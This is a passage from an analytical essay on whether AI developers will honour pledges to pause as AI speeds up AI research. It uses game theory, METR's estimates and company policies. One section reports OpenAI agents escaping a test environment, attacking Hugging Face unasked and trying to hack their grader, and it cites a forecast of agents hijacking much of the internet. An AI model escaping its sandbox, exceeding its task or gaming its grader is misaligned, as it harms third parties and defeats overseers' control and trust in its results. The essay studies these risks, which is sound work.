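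Different reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave estimated speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. That last figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make the recent change look too large, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. METR still judged the speed-up to be about 2, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3, and Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, noted that METR's team was not unanimous. These estimates all concern well-specified tasks, whose results a program or a model can grade. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported METR's warning that progress on messier work might not have accelerated as much.

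The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its speed. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably played a large part late in 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind these conclusions, and Brinsa wrote that the company's employees had not agreed on AI's share. One of them thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

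The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, explains METR's finding differently. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before answering, but Anthropic's did not. On this account, Anthropic got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later, and its use of AI agents contributed little to the speedup. If that is right, Anthropic's speed may stay near 2 instead of rising with each new model. METR's redacted evidence may rule this out, but the public scores don't, because both explanations predict a lasting increase in Anthropic's speed.

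If Anthropic paused for three months while working at 1.9 times its earlier speed, it would lose as much progress as it used to make in 5.7 months. METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 gives a loss of 3.9 to 9 months. If AI contributed 80% of the extra speed, pausing only the automated work would lose about 2.2 months. These losses are significant, but much smaller than the 30 months a developer would lose in a three-month pause at ten times its ordinary speed. If G in the numerical example rose in proportion to the progress lost, and its starting value of 2 corresponded to a speed-up of 1.2, then METR's figure of 1.9 would put G at about 3.2, and a speed-up of 6 would put it at 10.

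### Why the gain may not peak at the threshold

Computing power is the most obvious limit on G. Researchers need it to test their ideas, so faster thinking alone may leave them waiting for experiments. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked out how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to be to double the company's overall progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment.

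Progress comes from more computing power and from better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve about two and a half to three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. Cotra assumed that research labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally in finding those methods. In her simple model, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in methods, or roughly 4 to 9 times after allowing for uncertainty. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she raised her guess to about 10 times.

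That is close to the average answer in informal polls of Anthropic's employees, who said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In an earlier, more cautious estimate, Kwa (2026) considered Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024, and concluded that coding agents had made researchers more than twice as productive, but not necessarily eight times as productive.

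On the same model, ten times the ordinary speed appears to be a long way off. If computing power and better methods contribute equally to ordinary progress, as in the example from Anthropic's policy, and computing power grows no faster than usual, methods would have to improve 19 times as fast. That would require research labour to speed up by about 360 times, even before ideas got harder to find. Automation might supply that much labour, since Forethought expects a developer to be able to run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. But Forethought guesses that full automation would initially cut the doubling time of software efficiency from about six months to one or two, a software speed-up of 3 to 6 times.

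Economists disagree about how tightly computing power limits research. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data from four AI companies between 2014 and 2024 to estimate whether extra research labour could substitute for computing power. They found that it could in one version of their model, but the version that accounted for the growing size of frontier models suggested that it could not. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that computing power could run short for experiments, for running AI researchers or for training the final models. In any of these cases, more capable AI would add little if it needed a matching increase in computing power to be useful.

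A company might work around some of these shortages. Forethought pointed out that OpenAI had predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power, so AI researchers might learn a good deal from small experiments. They could also abandon unpromising experiments sooner and fix errors before running an experiment. Lorica (2026) reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress from accelerating further over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis.

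Tasks that AI still cannot do are another limit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates AI's capability, the share of research tasks it can perform, from its efficiency, the amount of research it produces per unit of computing power on those tasks. Greater efficiency eventually adds little if people must still do the remaining tasks at their old speed. The paper nevertheless found that efficiency was more likely than capability to hold back a self-sustaining acceleration. Returns to efficiency were lower than returns to capability in 80% of its simulated cases.

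Competitors may also copy some of what a developer discovers. Anthropic evidently worries about this, since it told METR that it meant its redactions to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If rivals could use a new method within weeks, its inventor would gain less from finding it first. A developer that paused could also copy others' methods afterwards. Both effects reduce G, although Anthropic would have little reason for such secrecy if its methods leaked immediately. What rivals gain during the pause enters the condition separately, through q and L.

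A developer will probably have much more to gain by continuing at the threshold than when it made its pledge, but the gain may not peak there. If r stays above 1, the monthly gain keeps growing after the threshold. If r is below 1, the gain is largest around the time of full automation and then shrinks, though it could remain high for a year. The size of the increase depends on computing power and on r, and the evidence so far supports a roughly twofold speed-up at one company.

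### Passing the line in small steps

METR's evidence suggests that the gain rises gradually rather than suddenly, so leaders may not know when they have to decide. Suppose a new model raises a developer's speed from 1.95 to 2.05 times the ordinary pace, and the developer has pledged to pause at 2. A three-month pause would give up 5.85 months of ordinary progress before the new model and 6.15 months after it. The danger changes about as little. A developer that found it acceptable to continue last month will therefore find few new reasons to stop this month, and it can repeat that argument after each small increase until its speed reaches 3.

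Anthropic's threshold, a doubling of research speed, shows how unclear the moment of crossing can be. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa compared this with the private version of the same report, which METR had read. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought it more likely too high than too low, but also said an overall speed-up above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

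By early November, Anthropic had written in the filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After reading METR's assessment and the latest version of Anthropic's policy, Cotra concluded that the company had already met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed the early-warning threshold by 15 July. METR also agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

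A developer can cross its threshold while the models just before and after it both look acceptably safe. Those judgements may be right, but they also mean the developer never meets the obvious emergency that people may have imagined would make it stop. Anthropic argued in its February risk report that the risk from automated research was very low. According to METR (2026), which reviewed the report in May, the company had focused too much on full automation and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before then.

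Measurement error gives the developer more room to delay a pause. METR's confidence interval runs from about 20% below its central estimate to nearly 50% above it. If future estimates were equally uncertain, a developer that waited until it was confident of having crossed a threshold set at a speed-up of 2 would wait for a central estimate of about 2.5. If it had to act as soon as it could not confidently rule out a crossing, it would act at about 1.4. The same pledge could therefore take effect at very different times, depending on whether it requires proof that the threshold has been crossed or proof that it hasn't. A developer that paused for three months would lose 4.2 months of ordinary progress at a speed-up of 1.4, and 7.5 months at 2.5.

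A gradual rise helps a developer that wants to keep its word, because it gives warning and lets the company pause while it still loses relatively little with each month of waiting. The speed-up also stops growing during a complete pause, unless the company learns new methods from outside. But to use these advantages, the developer must choose a particular month to pause, and that month will look much like the one before.

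### How nearness strengthens the case for stopping

In 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents left the company's test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task without being asked, and had tried to hack the system grading them. The incident hurt nobody and caused little economic damage. Amodei runs one of OpenAI's main competitors, so he had a reason to stress its failure, but he acknowledged that similar, less severe incidents had occurred at Anthropic and elsewhere. OpenAI paused some of its training afterward.

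The incident is better evidence about p, the added chance of disaster, than about H, the size of the disaster. It shows that agents can pursue a goal in ways their developer did not intend and can get past the limits of a test, but not how likely this is to end in a catastrophe. Amodei feared that more capable agents with the same faults could do far more harm. He worried that within six to twelve months a group of such agents might take over much of the internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's forecast. But if AI research moved at twice its ordinary speed, developers would make one to two years of ordinary progress in those six to twelve months, leaving them less time to repair the faults.

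Automated research adds the risk that a misaligned system helping to build its successor could pass on its faults, or introduce new ones where people no longer check the work closely. Forethought warned that safeguards adequate at one level of technology could quickly become insufficient, even without a sudden jump in ability. A developer therefore cannot rely on having enough time to correct a mistake in the next model.

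A pause also becomes more useful as models improve. Amodei thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because nobody could have done much with the time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any serious way. He wrote that studying them to learn about the risks of later systems was like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Current models have plenty of real faults to study, and he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

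AI could speed up that safety research as well. If it makes both kinds of work ten times as fast, a developer that stops building more capable models for three months gives up progress that would take 30 months without AI, but it can do 30 months' worth of safety research in the same period. To benefit, the developer must be allowed to use its AI for safety research during the pause and must trust the results, so the pledge would depend on the honesty of the systems being studied.

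### Which side grows faster

As the threshold approaches, anyone who bore all of the harm might see the case for stopping strengthen faster than the case for continuing. In the numerical example, the full expected harm rises by 20, from 10 to 30, while the gain, G, rises by only 8. A developer that counts 40% of the harm sees both grow by 8. If it counts less, the gain grows faster than the harm it counts. The figures are illustrative, so the 40% share applies only to this example, but some such share exists whenever the full harm grows faster than the gain.

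Economic theory gives some support for putting more weight on safety over time. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) discusses models by Jones and Aschenbrenner in which inventors can work on either ordinary or safety technology. As people get richer, more consumption adds less to their lives, but a better chance of survival stays just as valuable, so they accept slower growth in return for more safety. Aschenbrenner's model also contains an argument for speed. Faster growth may raise the risk each year but let a society afford real safety sooner, so that it spends fewer years in danger.

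A developer could use the second argument to justify continuing through the threshold, but the argument works only if safety improves quickly enough to shorten the dangerous period. The loop in Forethought's model could instead make systems more powerful much faster than people learn to control them. Both models also describe a whole society that shares both the growth and the risk, but most of the people an AI disaster would harm own no part of the company that caused it.

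The company does not receive all the benefits of its work either. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and patients would gain far more from this than any developer could charge them. A three-month delay could lead to many deaths, which is a reason to continue when judging for society as a whole. But a pause would postpone the cures, while a large enough disaster could prevent them altogether.

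A company's owners can lose no more than the company is worth, which limits how much harm they have a selfish reason to count. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported in June 2026 that investors had recently valued Anthropic at close to $1 trillion. If courts made such a company pay for all the damage it did, its owners would bear the full cost of a $300 billion disaster. A $10 trillion disaster would wipe out the company, but its owners would bear at most about a tenth of the cost. For owners who care only about their investment, s therefore falls as H grows.

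Suppose the developer in the example can lose at most 80, which is 40% of a disaster of 200. If better models raised H to 400 while p stayed at 15%, the expected harm to everyone would double from 30 to 60, but the developer's own expected loss would stay at 12. Its leaders might still care about the other 48, and some of them say publicly that they do, but they would have to give up profit to act on that concern.

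## How close rivals change the decision to stop

The biggest change in the numerical example is in the expected loss to a rival, q·L, which rises from 2 far from the threshold to 18 near it. L, the developer's loss if a rival wins the race, is 40 in both cases. A pause adds q to the rival's chance of winning, which is 5 percentage points far from the threshold and 45 near it. Because q depends on whether the rival pauses too, neither company can work out its best choice without guessing the other's.

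### When a promise to stop together can work

Suppose two identical developers, A and B, are both near the threshold, with the figures from the example, and the result for each is zero if both stop. If A continues, it gains 10 and avoids the loss of 4 from stopping, but it loses 3 for breaking its pledge and counts 12 of expected harm, for a net loss of 1. If B continues, A counts another 12 of expected harm whether or not A stops, because a disaster would also hurt a company that had paused. If A stops alone, it loses a further 18 by falling behind.

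The decision also depends on how much a developer gains by continuing while its rival pauses. The table shows A's results if that gain is 8, perhaps from customers won from B, and if it is zero. B's results mirror A's.

| | Prisoner's dilemma (racing ahead of a paused rival is worth 8) | Assurance game (racing ahead is worth nothing) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both stop | 0 | 0 |
| A stops, B continues | −30 | −30 |
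| A continues, B stops | 7 | −1 |
| Both continue | −13 | −13 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better to continue whatever B does. If B stops, A gets 7 by continuing and 0 by stopping. If B continues, A gets −13 by continuing and −30 by stopping. B reasons the same way, so both continue and get −13, although both would prefer to stop together and get 0. In the assurance game, A still does better to continue if B continues, but does better to stop if B stops.

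A conditional pledge ("we will stop if you stop") can work without any further penalty in an assurance game, because each developer wants to keep the pledge once the other has stopped. In a prisoner's dilemma, developer A would like developer B to believe the pledge and stop, and would then break it. A stronger commitment device could prevent this, but its strength, K, would have to rise from 3 to 10, which is half of the 20 that A would need to stop alone.

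Even in the assurance game, A should stop only if it is at least 94% sure that B will. If A stops and B does not, A ends up 17 worse off than if it had continued, but if A continues when B would have stopped, it gives up only 1. Two developers that both wanted to stop would therefore both continue if each were 90% sure that the other would stop.

Concern about the harm makes cooperation easier. If both developers counted 70% of the harm instead of 40%, they would be in an assurance game even with the extra payoff of 8 for racing ahead, and 80% confidence that the other would stop would be enough for each to stop.

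Commentators usually call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios did in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Martin used the same term in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, but explained that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wanted to slow down without some assurance that the other would not take advantage. That sounds more like an assurance game, because in a true prisoner's dilemma each company would continue even if it were certain that the other had stopped.

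Anthropic has described its own position in the same way, writing in a June 2026 essay on recursive self-improvement that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, emphasised how unusual this was for a market leader. But Gary Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, argued that Anthropic wanted people to talk about an option it did not plan to take, according to Outlook Business. The offer is not enough to settle who is right, because it requires nothing of Anthropic until its competitors stop, and a company that intended to race ahead of them could have made the same offer.

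Companies that face each other repeatedly can sometimes cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma, because each can punish the other later for cheating. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) lists the usual conditions: the players must be patient, the game must go on indefinitely, and everyone must be able to see what the others do. Automated AI research meets these conditions poorly. Companies train their models in private, and one that cheated at the threshold for pausing might get too far ahead for anyone to punish it.

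### What happens when competitors are level

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models how the closeness of rivals affects their caution. Each team has a skill level and chooses a level of caution between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus caution wins. The winner's caution is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. Enmity measures how much a team minds another team winning. At 0, it is just as happy for the other team to win as to win itself, and at 1, it considers the other team's win as bad as a disaster.

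If two teams know each other's skill, the leader's caution in equilibrium equals its lead in skill divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader were any more cautious, the follower would do better to take more risk and overtake it. When e is 1, a lead of 0.3 means a 70% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.1 means a 90% chance. Halving e reduces the chances to 40% and 80%.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that adding teams can increase the danger, and so can giving teams more information about everyone's capabilities. The teams in their model choose their caution separately and cannot make agreements. The finding about information seems to count against openness between rivals in that situation, but the model does not cover a developer that has agreed to pause and wants to know whether its rival is keeping the agreement.

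Older research on patent races found that closeness also makes competitors work harder. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), Harris and Vickers showed that the leader makes more effort than the follower, and that effort increases as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro's *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1987) found a similar result for a two-stage project: if the follower catches up, both firms intensify their research. A leader that pauses lets its rival catch up, which may also make the rival speed up. These economists did not model disasters, though, and they assumed that the winner takes the prize. A company that came second in AI might still have a profitable business, which would make L smaller.

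*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds promises and punishments to a model of a race between companies. Safe work costs money and proceeds at a speed of 1. Cutting corners costs nothing and is faster, at speed v, but a company that does it may lose everything it has won. When the final prize is much larger than the income along the way, the companies are better off as a group if they work safely, provided the chance of disaster is above 1 − 1/v. But companies that copy whatever succeeds end up cutting corners unless that chance is above 1 − 1/(3v). If cutting corners makes a company one and a half times as fast, individual and collective interests conflict when the chance of disaster is between 33% and 78%.

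In the model, the racers as a group do better by taking the risk when it is below 33%. This threshold would be a very poor guide for automated AI research, because the model assumes that a disaster harms only the careless company and that nobody outside the race has a stake in the result.

In the agreements Han and colleagues studied, two companies can promise each other to work safely before they start, and the promise takes effect only if both accept. A company that refuses may cut corners without punishment. If a company accepts and then cuts corners, its partner or an outside institution can slow it down, though a partner that does so also loses some speed. The study found that where interests conflict, these agreements produced more safe behaviour than punishment without agreements. They also left companies free to take risks where that was better for the group.

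Voluntary promises can work in a race if someone notices when a company breaks one and can slow that company down. AI developers can complain in public or hire away a competitor's staff, but only a government, or perhaps a supplier of computers, could reliably slow the competitor's research.

### How long a pause a lead can cover

Suppose a developer is six months ahead at the ordinary pace of progress and pauses for three months. How much of its lead it loses depends on how fast its rivals are working.

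| Rivals' speed | Progress they make in three months | Developer's lead after the pause | Longest pause before the lead is gone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 3 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| 1.5 times ordinary | 4.5 months | 1.5 months | 4 months |
| Twice ordinary | 6 months | None | 3 months |
| Three times ordinary | 9 months | 3 months behind | 2 months |

When a developer pledges to pause, a six-month lead over its rivals could give it time for a serious programme of safety tests. Near full automation, the same lead might allow only 18 days of testing, because rivals working at ten times the ordinary speed would catch up in that time.

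The best argument for thinking that rivals are closest at the threshold is that faster research shortens the leader's lead in calendar time, even if the follower gains no ground. If both companies double their speed, a follower that was six months behind needs only three months to cover the same gap.

The argument depends on the assumption that all companies speed up together. A company that gets a better model first can use it in its own research first, and may pull away. If a leader that was six months ahead worked at twice the ordinary speed for six months while its rivals stayed at the ordinary speed, its lead would grow to twelve months. It could then pause for three months and still be nine months ahead.

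Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison (2026) quoted on 10 June, accused Anthropic of increasing the imbalance of power by using its top-ranked model for frontier research while obstructing others who tried to do the same. Howard did not want to slow recursive self-improvement, but he suggested an "easy solution" for anyone who did. The leading developer would keep its best model out of its own research and let everybody else use it. He thought the frontier would then stop advancing by definition. But a competitor could use the model to build a better one, so the frontier could still advance under a different leader.

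A wider lead would help a developer keep its pledge, though perhaps not enough. If a wider lead brought q back to 5% in the numerical example, the reasons to continue would fall from 32 to 16, still just above the 15 for stopping. The developer would keep its pledge only if q fell to 2.5% or less.

So far, the evidence that one company is pulling far ahead is weak. METR measured a speed-up at Anthropic, but Amodei wrote in September that AI was starting to build its successors across the industry. If the other leading companies have sped up by a similar amount, Anthropic is still about as many months of progress ahead or behind as it was before, and everyone has less calendar time.

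### How far apart the developers are

OpenAI and Anthropic seem to be close. In June, Howard described Anthropic as the current top lab. On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported as a major advance in science, coding and cybersecurity. If the lead changed that summer, the gap was probably no more than a few months. But released models are an unreliable guide to who is ahead. Five days after Astra's release, OpenAI disclosed that a stronger, unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Neither company can be sure what unreleased models the other has, so each may think the race is closer than it is, or not realise that it is already behind.

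The gap between the United States and China is larger. Epoch AI estimated that from 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. Axios reported in the summer of 2026 that open-weight Chinese models were closing the gap. Anthropic has argued that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, which could slow China's attempts to catch up but does not translate directly into months of progress.

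If Chinese developers were still seven months behind and worked at the ordinary pace, all the American companies together could pause for three months and remain four months ahead. So Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was too sweeping in September when he gave the usual objection to any American slowdown: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Amodei that the American advantage leaves room for reasonable precautions.

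Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier," Part 2*, argued that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is nowhere near that long. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. American companies could therefore arrange a short pause among themselves, but a long one would need China's agreement.

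### Promises that depend on a competitor

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

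In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a promise to help a competitor that is ahead would reduce enmity, because a company that expects to help the winner loses less by coming second. The winner can also be more careful because nobody is trying to overtake it. But before helping, OpenAI would have to decide that a competitor was both ahead of it and trustworthy. As Felstead pointed out, each developer may believe that it is more careful than the others and conclude that it should keep going. Two companies that both thought this way would never help each other.

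OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework contains a rival clause that lets the company lower its own requirements if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the competitor's. Lower requirements could shorten the halt OpenAI has promised at the Critical level.

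The clause makes more sense for some dangers than for others. If criminals can already get help with a weapon from a competitor's model, refusing to help them may protect few people. Recursive self-improvement is different, because a second company that starts the process adds its own chance of losing control. OpenAI would find it hard to argue honestly that starting the process too did not meaningfully increase the risk.

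Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, introduced two promises to delay, one for when the company is clearly ahead and one for when all its close competitors are careful. Version 3.1 kept both. Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is much better and Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost, but the company will not necessarily delay its models.

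If Anthropic had a six-month lead and its rivals were moving at twice the ordinary speed, it would lose its significant lead in less than three months. Its duty to delay would then end, whether or not it had found adequate safeguards. This limits q·L, which makes the commitment easier to keep, but it also means that Anthropic would stop waiting just as the race became close.

The commitment about careful competitors resembles the assurance game, but it applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence about *all* of the relevant competitors. If there were three, and each independently had a 90% chance of being able to show that its models were safe, the chance that all of them could would be 73%. With five, it would be 59%. A single careless company would release Anthropic from this obligation, and Anthropic acknowledged that it would often lack the information to tell which situation it was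 in.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy makes it harder for executives to use competitors as an excuse. If the company decides to go ahead largely because other companies' models already pose similar risks, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy cannot approve that decision alone. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must also approve it, which they remain free to do.

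OpenAI's Charter would have a company stop if it was behind, while Anthropic's policy would have it stop if it was clearly ahead. Neither promise would stop two evenly matched companies if either had weak safeguards, although that is when the race models predict the most effort and the least caution. OpenAI's 2025 clause covers that case, but only allows the company to relax its standards.

### What the companies offered to do alone

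By 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition to the American government (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. They asked the government to support "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They said every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

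The petition's signatories asked for the ability to slow down later, but did not promise to do so even if the government provided the tools. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) contrasted this with the 2023 open letter, in which people mainly from outside the leading companies called for an immediate six-month pause. No company paused in response to that letter. This time OpenAI and Anthropic officially supported the petition, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published his opposition the same day, so even an agreement between the petition's two main corporate supporters would have left out a major competitor.

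John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a better reason for signing than the request itself. He wrote that the statement helped establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate, and that he wanted them to start designing ways to do so before the government got involved. Common knowledge can help in an assurance game, because each side learns that the other would like to stop, and that the other knows the same about it. But knowing this is still far short of being 94% confident that a competitor will turn down the gains from continuing.

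The September calls came from the companies' leaders and included one concrete offer. On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Amodei published his essay on pacing six days later, and Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, responded within hours.

| | Offered alone | Supported only as a joint effort |
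|---|---|---|
| Amodei (Anthropic) | Give outside evaluators employee-like access | Common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress among democracies, then coordination with authoritarian governments |
| Altman (OpenAI) | Give outside evaluators employee-like access | Pacing the frontier |
| Musk (xAI) | Nothing | Amodei's call in general |

Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reported that Musk's entire public response was "Dario is right" and that Anthropic was a major customer for his data centres. Altman went further, calling evaluators with access like Anthropic's a great idea and writing that "we will do the same". Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reported that Anthropic's version included desks, company laptops and the right to publish what the evaluators found.

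It makes sense that the companies agreed to admit evaluators before agreeing to anything else. Evaluators take up some staff time and may reveal something embarrassing, but admitting them does not require a company to give up months of progress. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, admitting them is attractive if customers or regulators reward it. It could also prepare for a later agreement, since Amodei considered evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down.

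Limits on speed directly affect a company's lead, and in September nobody offered to accept a general limit alone. Amodei specified that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. In Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman likewise supported safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards but said pacing did not mean stopping.

Parekh (2026) reported in *AI* that by November Anthropic had adopted a fixed wait of 14 days on its own, while Amodei proposed one of 60 to 90 days if the law required it of everyone. So the company would accept a wait four to six times as long if its American competitors had to observe it too. This is the clearest available measure of how much rivals affect Anthropic's willingness to wait, although a company gives up much less in a waiting period than in a full pause.

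Antitrust law is another obstacle to a joint limit. American law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and Felstead warned that a court might treat a coordinated pause as illegal without considering its safety benefits. A company that pauses by itself faces little legal risk because it has made no agreement. But notification, verification and penalties for cheating, which would make a joint pause more reliable, would also be evidence of an unlawful agreement. Amodei therefore asked Washington for a narrow waiver that would let competitors discuss safety. On 29 September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, whose terms *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord dealt with internal controls, audits and board oversight,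 according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

Even with a waiver, the companies might not want to stop together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he still thought "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable", though Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He may have meant a long or indefinite pause, which would be consistent with Anthropic's conditional offer in June. But if he also meant a short pause that every leading developer observed, Anthropic would not be in the assurance game, and proof that its rivals had stopped would not be enough to make it stop too.

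## Whether money already spent makes stopping harder

Money that a developer has already spent should not affect whether it stops. If a company has spent $10 billion on a data centre, that money is gone whether the company pauses or continues. Economists call this a sunk cost and consider it a mistake to continue a project just to avoid wasting the money already spent on it.

Past investment can give a developer good reasons to continue even if it ignores sunk costs. It can leave the developer with bills it must keep paying during a pause, and it can make the next stage of the work unusually cheap. Both can add to F, the financial cost of stopping, which rises from 1 to 4 in the numerical example.

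### What belongs in the cost of stopping

A computing contract can make a pause more expensive, even though it resembles a sunk cost in that the developer owes the same amount whether or not it pauses. During a pause, the developer may be paying for computers that its research isn't using. Suppose that G, the gain from continuing, is calculated after subtracting the cost of the computers used for research. If the developer could hand the computers back for three months and stop paying for them, a pause would cost it only G. If it has to keep paying, it loses G and still owes the bill, so the bill belongs in F. Anything useful it does with the computers during the pause reduces F.

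Debt repayments and ageing equipment work the same way. If chips worth $6 billion lost all their value at a steady rate over five years, a developer that left them idle for three months would lose $300 million of that value and get nothing in return.

Some computing contracts let a developer leave early, but doing so may not save money in a short pause. According to inter.capital, an investment website, Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing under a contract that runs to May 2029, and either side can end it with 90 days' notice. If Anthropic gave notice on the first day of a three-month pause, it would pay for the whole pause and lose the computers when it ended. In a year-long pause, giving notice on the first day would save nine months of payments, or $11.25 billion.

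Past spending can also raise G. Suppose a training run costs $10 billion and produces a model worth $8 billion, so it isn't worth starting. A developer that has already spent $9 billion can get the model for $1 billion more, so it should finish if it considers only the money. Similarly, a company that has already built its data centres and collected its training data may be able to begin automated AI research at little extra cost. The developer is comparing only future costs with future benefits, though an outsider might mistake this for the sunk-cost fallacy.

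A long computing contract is therefore like a commitment device in reverse, because it raises the cost of keeping the promise.

### A data centre during a three-month pause

Suppose a developer pays $100 million a month for a data centre under a contract it cannot cancel, and pauses its research there for three months. The $300 million bill represents the 4 units of F in the numerical example.

| Use of the data centre | Bill | Value to the developer | F in dollars | F in the example's units |
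|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Idle | $300 million | None | $300 million | 4.0 |
| Serving customers | $300 million | $180 million | $120 million | 1.6 |
| Safety research | $300 million | $150 million | $150 million | 2.0 |

The second row assumes that the developer can switch 60% of the computers to running its existing models for customers, and that each dollar of computing brings in a dollar of revenue. The revenue assumption may be low, because Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported that Anthropic makes more than two dollars for every dollar it spends on computing. But a developer that suddenly had more capacity to sell might have to cut its prices to fill it.

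In the third row, the developer uses the computers for safety research that it would otherwise have been willing to pay $150 million for. This reduces F but brings in no money, so a developer short of cash would still have to find the full $300 million.

Switching to customers cuts F by 60%, but the developer in the example would still break its pledge, because the reasons to continue fall only from 32 to 29.6, while the reasons to stop remain at 15. The penalty needed to make the developer stop falls from 20 to 17.6.

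The switch would also be harder for a whole company than for one data centre. By Kahn's figures, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research in the first half of 2026, and $2.4 billion on serving customers. If it moved a tenth of its research computing to customers, it would have about 40% more capacity for them. If it moved all of it, it would have five times as much, and customers would be very unlikely to want that much more at a price near the current one. A pledge that stops only automated research would leave fewer computers to redeploy, because human researchers could keep using the rest.

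### What Anthropic has committed to pay

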